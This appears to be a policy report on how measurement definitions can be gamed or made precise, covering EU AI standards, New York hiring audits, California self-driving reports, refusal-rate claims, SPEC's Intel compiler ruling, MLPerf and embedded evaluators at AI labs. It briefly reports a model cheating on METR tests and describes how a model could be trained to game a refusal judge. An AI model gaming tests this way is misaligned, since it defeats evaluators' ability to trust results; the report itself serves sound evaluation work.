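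Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards that require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their accuracy metrics. It also asked for specific metrics for certain systems, but only "where justified". The request defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for.

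The general standard on accuracy, now a separate part of a planned series, is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as a set of terms, requirements and guidance not specific to any sector. A standard that covers every sector can hardly set the right balance between missed cancers and false alarms. Standards for particular tasks could be more specific, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* describes the computer vision draft as defining several evaluation methods and advising on how to choose among them. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists other task-specific standards in progress for language processing and for classification.

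The timetable has slipped repeatedly, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows:

- The standards bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and the second, August 2025.
- In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.
- By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had come out, and it covers quality management.
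- The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as education and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

In 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the last two dates, partly because the standards were late. The amendments (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) also let the Commission limit the accuracy requirement for some regulated products if other product law protects people at least as well. A melanoma detector might then have to meet medical-device rules instead.

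The EU leaves the metric open because it follows its general approach to product safety. The law sets the required result, and standards and companies work out the technical means, so that the law doesn't go out of date. The Commission also accepts that standards can't cover every intended purpose. The duty to declare accuracy doesn't apply yet, so nobody can have evaded it.

### The impact ratio in New York City

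New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, does fix a formula. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = rate for the group ÷ rate for the group with the highest rate

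If the tool selects candidates, the rate is the selection rate, the share of the group that it selects. If the tool gives scores, the rate is the scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median of all candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 52 | 48 | 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92 |
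| Get an interview | 15 | 5 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.92 even if men were three times as likely as women to get an interview, because the scoring rate counts a candidate just above the median the same as the best candidate.

In 2023, Filippi and colleagues at the auditing company Holistic AI argued that the median formula can miss large differences between groups, as could the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores. They found the same problem in real recruitment data. A software company could exploit this to get a good ratio by adjusting scores near the median and leaving the top of the list unchanged. There is no public evidence that any company has done so.

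The city needed a second formula because many tools only produce a score, and a person then decides whom to interview, so the tool has no selection rate. For employers that have a cut-off score, using their actual cut-off would have been better.

The auditor can also leave a group that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios. This is statistically reasonable, since one more hire in a group of ten moves its rate by 10 points. The summary must still give the group's size and rate. Under certain conditions, an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, which could hide a poor ratio at its own company.

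The biggest choice the law leaves open is whether it applies at all. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that describes the score as one of several equal factors is therefore exempt, and outsiders can't see how much weight the score really had.

In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They called the absence of a report "null compliance" because the employer may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have been more likely to conclude that the law didn't apply to them, but the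 study couldn't establish this.

Groves and colleagues, also writing in 2024, concluded from interviews that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. This supports the suspicion about scope and is better evidence of avoidance than anything known about the formula, though using an exemption is legal.

Some employers seem to have broken the rules. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases. The city had been acting mainly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that a tool scored them, and it had received only two in two years.

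### Disengagements in California

For years, people who wanted to rank self-driving car companies divided the miles each company drove in California by its number of disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report their test cars' disengagements every year. The regulation defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

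Whether safety required it depends on what the car would have done otherwise. Suppose test drivers cover 100,000 miles and take over 200 times, 20 times after a failure, 30 times to avoid danger and 150 times as a precaution:

| What counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover | 200 | 500 |
| Failures and danger | 50 | 2,000 |
| Failures only | 20 | 5,000 |

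Companies did count differently. Google, in its first report, used a simulator to replay what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. It reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015. Apple changed its method partway through its first reports:

| Apple's test period | What it counted | Disengagements | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Every one | 76,557 | 56,135 |
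| July to November 2018 | "Important" ones | 28 | 24,604 |

The rate fell by a factor of about 1,200, and nearly all of that drop must have come from the new definition. Under it, Apple counted a disengagement as important if it could have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Apple explained the change to the DMV, and the new count was arguably closer to the regulation. But anyone who compared Apple's early figures with Google's would have learned very little about the two companies' cars.

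A company could also stay out of the reports. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California*, which covers more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, lists what the reports left out: private roads, other states, simulation, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's six-level scale, which require a human to watch the road. Companies also didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which they need to offer a commercial service to the public. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years because it classed its driver-assistance software as Level 2. The DMV knew about this classification, and whether it was avoidance depends on whether one thinks Level 2 was the right label.

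There seems to be no proven case of a company breaking the definition to improve its ranking. The DMV said the reports gave insight into each company's operations and were not designed for comparing companies. That is a fair reason not to require a uniform count, but the DMV published the figures side by side every year, so comparisons were inevitable.

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new self-driving rules that drop disengagement reports. A California State Assembly briefing (2026) calls the rules the most significant update since 2018. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. It also describes the old rule as covering *any* deactivation of the autonomous mode, although the rule's text defined disengagement more narrowly.

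Companies must now report a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and it counts only if the test driver takes over in response. Interested parties had asked for this metric during the consultation, arguing that the old one led to burdensome reporting of events unrelated to safety.

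In the example above, the 20 failures would clearly count and the 150 precautionary takeovers would not. The 30 takeovers to avoid danger are less clear. If every sensor and computer is working but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed, a company could call that a malfunction or a poor decision by a working system. If all 30 cases are like this, the first reading gives a failure every 2,000 miles and the second gives one every 5,000. Those 30 are also the cases a safety regulator should most want to hear about.

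The new rules also expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Collisions per mile is a cruder measure, because collisions are rare and some are the other driver's fault, but a company has much less room to decide whether one happened.

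## Writing a definition that gives one answer

California's new failure count is open to dispute because the rule doesn't specify how to treat a bad decision by a working system. Writing out the whole calculation and trying it on awkward cases can reveal such gaps before a company finds them. A typical safety claim, such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests", has many details to write out.

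### Rewriting the claim

Suppose a developer sends a model each of 400 harmful requests five times, and a judge sorts the 2,000 responses. Replies that decline but offer safe help count as refusals here.

| Requests | Refusals | Partial compliance | Full compliance | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
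| All responses | 1,924 | 24 | 32 | 20 |

The developer gets 98% by counting partial compliance as refusal and dropping the responses that timed out, which leaves 1,948 of 1,980. Nothing in the claim rules this out. A full definition would:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| System and settings | The version released on 1 October, through the developer interface, with standard safeguards on, no added instructions, temperature 1 and default reasoning effort |
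| Request population | 400 requests drawn at random from a pool of 5,000 explicit English requests that two reviewers agree break the developer's published policy |
| Attempt budget | Five separate conversations per request, with one message each and no attack |
| Judge | A named version of a language model with a published rubric. Partial compliance is not a refusal. People check a random sample of its labels |
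| Denominator | All 2,000 responses |
| Aggregation | The share refused for each request, averaged over requests. Also the share of requests refused all five times |
| Missing results | A response that times out counts as a failure to refuse. The tester reruns a request only if it never reached the model |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval calculated across requests, because five responses to the same request aren't independent |

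The claim then becomes: "In five tries at each of 400 explicit English requests that break our policy, the October version refused 96.2% of the time (95% interval 95.3% to 97.1%), and it refused all five times on 85% of the requests." This is longer but still fits in one sentence, and the table can go underneath.

The timeout rule is reasonable because refusals are usually short, so a response that runs out of time is more likely to be an answer than a refusal.

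The request population is probably the most important part of the definition, and it is the part that "harmful requests" describes worst. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with a NIST centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale believes earlier benchmarks concentrated on explicitly harmful requests, while DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Models answered most of these questions, even when they recognised the possible misuse. Many of those answers may have been fine, but a 96.2% refusal rate on explicit requests doesn't measure how models handle such cases, so the claim has to keep the word "explicit".

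The developer also needs to measure the judge's error rate. Suppose people relabel 300 of the 1,924 responses that the judge called refusals and find that 3 of them actually helped. They also relabel all 56 that it called partial or full compliance and find that 7 were refusals. The corrected count is 1,924 × 0.99 + 7, or about 1,912, which gives 95.6%. Even a 1% error rate among the judge's refusals means it missed about 19 failures, compared with 49 that it found correctly. With only 3 errors in 300 labels, the number of missed failures could plausibly be from 4 to 56. The developer would need far more human labels to justify reporting 96.2% to a tenth of a percentage point.

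The developer also cannot reuse an error rate from another test. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) built an AI judge to find incomplete definitions in the public records of medical trials. It caught 91% of the incomplete definitions in the original records but only 67% in the latest versions of those records, where incomplete definitions were rarer.

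### Code, test cases and configuration strings

Even a careful table leaves small questions open, and these are easier to settle in code. A reference implementation is published code whose output defines the metric. Post gives the example of parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. To score a parser, researchers must decide, for example, whether to count punctuation and whether to treat two similar labels as equivalent. They adopted one program, evalb, with a parameter file that specifies these choices, and Post credits it with almost thirty years of comparable scores.

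The code needs test cases, which are sample inputs paired with their correct outputs. For the refusal rate, these might include half a recipe (not a refusal), a safe alternative (a refusal) and a reply that only translates the request into another language, which someone will have to decide how to classify. Test cases also catch faults in the code itself. Testing one answer that partly overlapped the right text would have exposed the "partial match" rule that never gave partial credit.

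A language-model judge makes this harder, because it can label the same response differently on different days, and its owner can withdraw it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider groups requests. A judge with downloadable weights is therefore better for a definition meant to last, even if a newer closed model is slightly more accurate.

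Shared code still has settings, and readers need to know which ones the evaluator used. SacreBLEU, Post's program for scoring translations, prints them in a string that researchers can paste beside the score. This is one of his examples, without the version number at the end:

`BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1+s.exp+t.wmt14+tok.13a`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital letters count |
| l.en-de | English to German |
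| #.1 | One reference translation |
| s.exp | Exponential smoothing, which deals with n-gram lengths that have no matches |
| t.wmt14 | The 2014 competition's test set, in the 2,737-sentence version |
| tok.13a | The competition's standard tokenizer |
| v.1.2.10 | The version of SacreBLEU |

The test-set entry shows which version the researcher used, because the 3,004-sentence version has a different code, wmt14/full. This line records the choices that caused most of the variation in BLEU scores.

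Agreeing on a setting matters more than finding the best one. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores*, a guide for translation researchers, argues that researchers who pick the most accurate tokenizer for a language can no longer compare their scores with anyone else's, and their scores may not even be closer to human judgements. In one of its examples, the BLEU score rose by about 3 points when the text was already tokenized and SacreBLEU's own tokenizer was switched off.

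A string for the refusal rate could be just as compact: `REFUSAL+m.oct01+safeguards.on+set.explicit-1.2+k.5+judge.J3+partial.no+timeout.fail+v.2.0.1`. Neither string records how many model versions the developer tested before choosing this version.

### Versions and saved results

The network recommends three-part version numbers for evaluations. The first part changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. But a bug fix can change scores a lot. When METR corrected its curve fitting, some time horizons fell by up to 20%. It would be safer to keep a set of saved answers and treat any update that changes their scores as a new version of the metric, whatever the reason for the update.

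Saved results also let other people use a different definition. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model did and how the judge scored it, along with the model version, provider, settings and an identifier for the exact code. Other people can calculate every refusal rate in this section from a file with 2,000 rows, each giving a request number, a category, the attempt and the judge's label. Evaluators can share that file without publishing 32 successful answers to dangerous requests, which nobody should do. An outsider who doubts the judge's labels would still need access to the text to check them.

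### Registering the definition before the test

A complete definition doesn't show whether the developer wrote it before or after seeing the results. Medical researchers deal with this by registering the outcomes a trial will measure in a public database before the trial starts.

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, uses a framework from Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov results database*, with four levels of detail. *Outcomes in Cochrane Systematic Reviews Addressing Four Common Eye Conditions* illustrates them with a trial of eyesight, and they carry over to the refusal test fairly easily:

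| Level | Eye trial | Refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Visual acuity | Refusal of explicit harmful requests |
| Specific measurement | Snellen chart | The 400 requests and the named judge |
| Specific metric | Change from baseline | Share of five responses refused, for each request |
| Method of aggregation | Mean of the group | Mean over the 400 requests |

Researchers running a trial also have to state when they measure the outcome, such as three months after treatment. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is stating the exact version and the test date.

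Specifying each level rules out some alternatives. A researcher who registers only "visual acuity" can still choose among several charts, then between the final value and the change, and then between a mean and the percentage of patients who improved. Three options at each of the last three levels would give 27 possible results. Fusco, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also argue in *Evidence that multiplicity in outcome definitions could introduce selective outcome reporting* that registering a trial doesn't prevent bias if the outcomes aren't fully defined.

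Many trial outcomes are not completely defined when they are registered. Zarin and colleagues found that 61 of 100 sampled outcomes were too vague about the metric. Ying and colleagues examined 538 outcomes from original registrations and judged only 12.8% to be completely defined, compared with 74.5% in the latest versions of those records. Researchers had filled in most of the details after registering, when some of them may have seen data. In the wider sample of 150 trials, 19.7% of the original outcomes had disappeared from the latest version, and 34.2% of the outcomes in the latest version were new. Some of these changes will have improved the trials, but the study doesn't show how many were selective.

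For AI evaluations, the network calls preregistration best practice. It describes a strict form, in which the evaluators draft, review and approve both the experiments and an outline of the results report before they begin work with the model. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for this. But in the database that Reuel and colleagues assembled, none of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a preregistration. (The field is new and much of the data comes from automatic collection, so a few registrations may exist without a link.)

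Registration is also easier to fake in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves many hospitals, so it is hard to run one in secret and register it afterwards. A developer can run 2,000 requests in an afternoon, look at the results and then register the most flattering definition. Registration is therefore much better evidence when the evaluator didn't get the model, or the developer didn't get the requests, until after the registration date.

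### Showing every defensible result

Sometimes there is no single best definition. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a partial answer is a refusal, for instance. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, three behavioural scientists, proposed a method for such cases, specification-curve analysis, which they published in 2020. It has three steps:

1. List every calculation that is a sensible way to answer the question, statistically valid and not a duplicate of another.
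2. Run them all, and plot the results in order with the choices behind each one.
3. Test whether the results as a whole could be due to chance.

The refusal test has three disputed choices with two options each, which makes eight calculations:

| Aggregation | Partial compliance | Timeouts left out | Timeouts count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over responses | Counts as refusal | 98.4% | 97.4% |
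| Average over responses | Doesn't count | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| Requests refused every time | Counts as refusal | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Requests refused every time | Doesn't count | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The original 98% is the highest of the eight results. That doesn't prove selective calculation, but the eight results show how much each choice matters. Changing the aggregation alone lowers the result by 2.4 to 11.2 points, while changing either of the other two choices alone changes it by 1 to 6 points.

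The eight results aren't independent measurements, so their average has no particular meaning. The method is more useful for comparing models. If a new model refuses more often than the old one in all eight cells, that finding doesn't depend on the definition. For the third step, an evaluator could swap the two models' results on about half of the requests, chosen at random, recalculate all eight differences, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the random swaps rarely produce differences as large and consistent as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

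Somebody still has to decide which calculations are defensible. A developer could add several lenient ones to make 98% look typical, and a critic could add strict ones to make it look extreme. Registering the list beforehand also helps prevent this. Evaluators can reasonably leave out a calculation that answers a different question. For example, somebody who only wants to know what happens on a single try can ignore the bottom half of the table.

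### What current guidance asks for

NIST released a draft of its *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting results. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), NIST asks evaluators to document what they want to measure, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The practices are voluntary, and the international network was still citing the draft in July.

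The draft leaves the number of attempts largely open. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who have their own reliability metrics to promote, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task. The refusal test supports their position. A model that always failed on the same 15 requests and never on the others would average 96.25%, almost the same as the model in the example, whose failures are spread over 60 requests. The developer could fix 15 known weaknesses, but unpredictable failures are harder to fix and easier for a persistent user to exploit. One run per request could not distinguish the two models. Item-level results would reveal the difference, but the draft only asks evaluators to "consider" reporting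 them.

The network's July guidance is more specific in places. It asks evaluators to state how they combine attempts, check AI judges against human labels, and divide the test items into three separate sets. They try things out on a handful of items, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of them, and report the score from the remaining 20–30%. The split costs precision, though. If the refusal test kept only 100 of its 400 requests for the final score, the margin of error would double, from about 1 point to 2. (The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large set wouldn't need them.)

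However, the guidance doesn't specify how accurate a judge has to be, and it leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should do first. It also excludes refusal testing, measures of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. Most of its advice would also suit a refusal rate, but because refusal testing is excluded, a developer could publish a refusal rate without following that advice and still comply with the guidance.

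Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards*, from June, presents a reporting system that traces each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH," for example, refers to accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The system shows readers which of 28 fields are missing, but it doesn't give grades or require anyone to fill in the missing ones. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields filled in.

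### Whether these practices change anything

The best evidence comes from outside AI safety. When leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73% in about five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The rise was too fast to be a coincidence, though Ying and colleagues' results show that the requirement didn't make the entries complete. *Preregistration Works*, an analysis of animal studies, found that preregistration was associated with better reporting. But 28.2% of the answers it checked were inconsistent with the plan, and undisclosed deviations were common. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful anyway, which could explain some of the better reporting.

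In machine translation, *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* calls SacreBLEU the de facto standard. That is one practitioner's judgement, but it is plausible, since the program saved researchers work by downloading the test sets for them. Filling in a form with 28 fields adds work, which may be one reason so few evaluators supply the information.

There is no comparable evidence yet that guidance has changed how AI developers report safety results. Reuel and colleagues' figures are from a single point in time, only a few months after NIST's draft. Repeating the count in a year or two would be a reasonable test.

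### Are precise rules easier to game?

A developer who knows exactly how a tester will score refusals can train the model to do well on that score. For example, if the judge gives too much weight to the opening of a reply, the model might learn to start every reply with an apology. This is a serious objection to precise definitions, because a vaguer promise to "refuse harmful requests reliably" gives the developer no exact target.

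Lawyers have a similar argument about rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply each time. Rules are therefore better when the same kind of case comes up often. Benchmark scores fit this description, since Reuel and colleagues' database alone contains about 102,000 of them. A standard also needs someone to judge whether it has been met, and a company that publishes its own refusal rate usually makes that judgment itself.

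A vague definition protects less against gaming than the objection implies. With the original claim, the developer could get from 85% to 98% without changing the model, whereas under the precise definition it at least has to make the model behave differently on the test.

The formula can also be public while the requests stay secret. The tester can publish the judge's rubric, a few examples, and how it draws requests from the pool, then draw a new set for every release. Scale held back DualChem's data to avoid overfitting, and its head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to tests that circulate widely. If the requests are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are harmful, but a few trusted reviewers could.

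Kaplow also pointed out that a rule doesn't have to be simple. When a rule misses cases, it is usually because the rule is crude, and more detail can fix that. Behaviour that nobody foresaw is a harder problem. METR had a clear rule for cheating, but it still had to use its judgement when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the rule gave a meaningless number. A good definition therefore needs a clause that lets the evaluator withhold the score or add a warning in such cases, but only if it publishes its reason and the number that the rule would have given.

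## Run rules, audits and outside testing

A clause that allows an evaluator to withhold a score only helps if the evaluator is willing to use it. A company that calculates its own score and uses it to sell a product has an incentive not to. Computer makers have had this problem for decades, and they deal with it through run rules, which are binding requirements for how a tester may run a benchmark and report the result.

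### Base, peak and full disclosure

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a nonprofit whose members include the leading hardware companies. Its CPU 2017 benchmark measures how fast a computer runs 43 programs, grouped into four suites. SPEC supplies the source code, and the tester chooses a compiler (the software that turns source code into processor instructions) and its settings. For each program, SPEC's tools divide the time on a reference machine by the time on the tested machine. A suite's score is the geometric mean of these ratios.

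The rules settle several choices that AI benchmarks often leave open:

- Repeated runs. The tester runs each program three times and the tools take the median, or runs it twice and they take the slower time. Nobody can report the best run.
- Tuning. For the base score, the tester must use one common set of compiler settings for every program in a suite. For the optional peak score, the tester can tune the settings for each program. A company that publishes a peak score on SPEC's website must publish the base score too.
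- The product. Customers must be able to get everything the tester used within three months of publication. A tester who learns that the final version will be more than 1.75% slower than the pre-release one has to republish. (Meta's special version of Llama 4 would have failed a rule like this.)
- Disclosure. The tester must publish enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the result, including every setting that differs from the default. If a company advertises a score elsewhere, any SPEC member can demand the raw file, and the company has 10 working days to supply it.
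- Labels. A company can publish an estimate, but it has to write "est." next to each estimated number. A footnote at the bottom of the page isn't enough.

SPEC has no independent auditor. Its rules assume that testers are honest, and it relies on reproducible results and on peer review before it publishes anything on its own site.

Under SPEC's Rule 1.4, a company that publishes a result is also claiming that its methods speed up a class of programs larger than the benchmark, and recommending them for such programs. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish an optimisation that happens to help the benchmark from one that targets it.

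### The Intel compiler ruling

Early in 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results, mostly for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. In the note, which appears in full on SPEC's page for an xFusion server, SPEC ruled that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC cited rule 1.4 and said it would no longer publish results that use this optimisation.

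TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes an estimate by the hardware site Phoronix that the optimisation raised the overall speed score for integer programs by 9% and the rate score by about 4%. The rate score measures how much work a machine does when it runs many copies of a program at once. Xalancbmk is one of ten programs in each suite, so it would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10) to raise the geometric mean by 9%, and about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4%. On the 4% estimate, the xFusion server's rate score of 282 would have been about 271 without the optimisation.

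ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* supports an effect of roughly this kind. It compares a marked result with one from a server that had a newer, slightly faster Intel chip with almost the same core design, and used a compiler without the optimisation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

SPEC (2022) published one of the results in September 2022, about 17 months before the note appeared, and SPEC (2023) was still publishing results with the optimisation in June 2023. By the time SPEC marked them, Intel had already removed the optimisation from the compiler that testers were using for its next generation of chips, and the warning came too late for anyone who had bought a server because of the old scores.

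TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit and concludes that Intel cheated. But SPEC's note doesn't explain how SPEC found the problem or accuse anyone of bad intent, and SPEC keeps the results in its database "for historical reference". The server makers that submitted the results may not have known what Intel's compiler was doing.

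### Why a purpose clause helped

CPU 2017 also has a technical rule against targeting the benchmark, which bars testers from using the names of its files, variables or subroutines in their compiler settings. But a compiler can target the benchmark without those names by recognising a pattern in the code. xFusion listed its settings in full, and they look like ordinary settings for producing fast code. The program also produced correct output, and anyone with the same compiler could have reproduced the time.

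A result can therefore satisfy the ban on names, the correctness check and the disclosure rules, and still be a poor guide to how fast a customer's own programs will run. Rule 1.4 addresses that problem directly. Under another rule, SPEC's statement of purpose decides the matter when the detailed rules are unclear or don't cover the case, so a company can't defend a method merely because no detailed rule forbids it.

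A purpose clause gives companies less warning of what will count as a breach. SPEC's note contains no measurements, so outsiders can't check the ruling.

SPEC retired CPU 2017 in November 2026, according to SPEC's page for the benchmark. The rules for its successor, CPU 2026, turn much of the old purpose clause into a test. They ban the "benchmark special", which SPEC defines as a method artificially or narrowly tuned to one of its benchmarks:

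- A method is a special if, for example, it depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.
- It isn't a special if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on and ten with it off.
- If both of these are true, or neither is, SPEC considers softer signs, such as whether the method's conditions are too specific for a real program to meet.

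This gives companies much clearer notice and reserves judgement for the hard cases. The 1.75% test has a weakness, because a company needs only one program that benefits and can search thousands to find it. SPEC's right to inspect the code and inputs should help.

AI benchmarks could borrow the idea by requiring developers who use a special prompt or scaffold to show that it also raises scores on similar tasks outside the benchmark.

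### MLPerf's two divisions

MLPerf, which MLCommons runs, measures how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models. A company can report a higher speed by improving its chip or by using a smaller model. Suppose chip A runs a standard model at 1,000 answers a second and chip B runs it at 1,500. If A's maker shrinks the model, losing some accuracy but raising A's speed to 2,500, a table that combined all the results would rank A first even though B is faster on the same model.

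MLPerf's closed division prevents this by requiring every entrant to use the same model, or a mathematically equivalent one, and to reach a set level of quality. In the tests of running a model, this is typically 99% of the original's accuracy. Differences in speed then come from the hardware and the software that drives it. In the open division, entrants can change or retrain the model. That is useful too, since a customer may be happy with a smaller model, but it answers a different question. MLPerf publishes the two sets of results separately. (SWE-bench's split between its "bash only" table and its full leaderboard is similar.)

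MLPerf entrants submit their code and logs by a common deadline, then examine each other's submissions and can raise objections before MLCommons publishes the results. Most of the reviewers are competitors, so they have the skill and the motive to find faults, and MLCommons needs few auditors of its own. But they have little reason to object to a trick they all use. Companies also choose which tests to enter, and peer review doesn't stop them from avoiding tests they would do badly on.

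AI developers have tried something loosely similar. In August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, a finding that is more credible coming from a rival. But the two companies used different tests, so the exercise didn't produce a common score for comparing the models.

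### Common reruns and access to internal models

An outside organisation can produce comparable scores by running the same benchmark on every public model with the same prompt, scaffold and number of allowed attempts. Epoch AI does this for several of the benchmarks in this report. A rerun rarely needs the developer's permission, but it reveals little about how the developer trained the model, how many versions it discarded, or how its unreleased models behave.

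For those questions, an evaluator needs access from the company. With fairly light access, the evaluator reviews the company's own report, as METR did in May with a section of Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists what METR had seen: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is enough to find flaws in an argument, but the company still chooses most of the evidence.

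For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR applied one process to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw reasoning. METR declared that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. For comparing companies, internal access with a common process seems better than a public rerun or a separate arrangement with each company.

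### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a longer period. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which are the most detailed of the four:

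| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and staff |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
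| Public objections | METR can question a redaction without revealing its content | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's evaluators fall into three tiers with different amounts of freedom. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, in the highest tier, has more freedom than the others, and Anthropic can't veto its findings.

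OpenAI's November announcement also allows it to request publication delays, but its limits on conversations may matter more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

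These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list.

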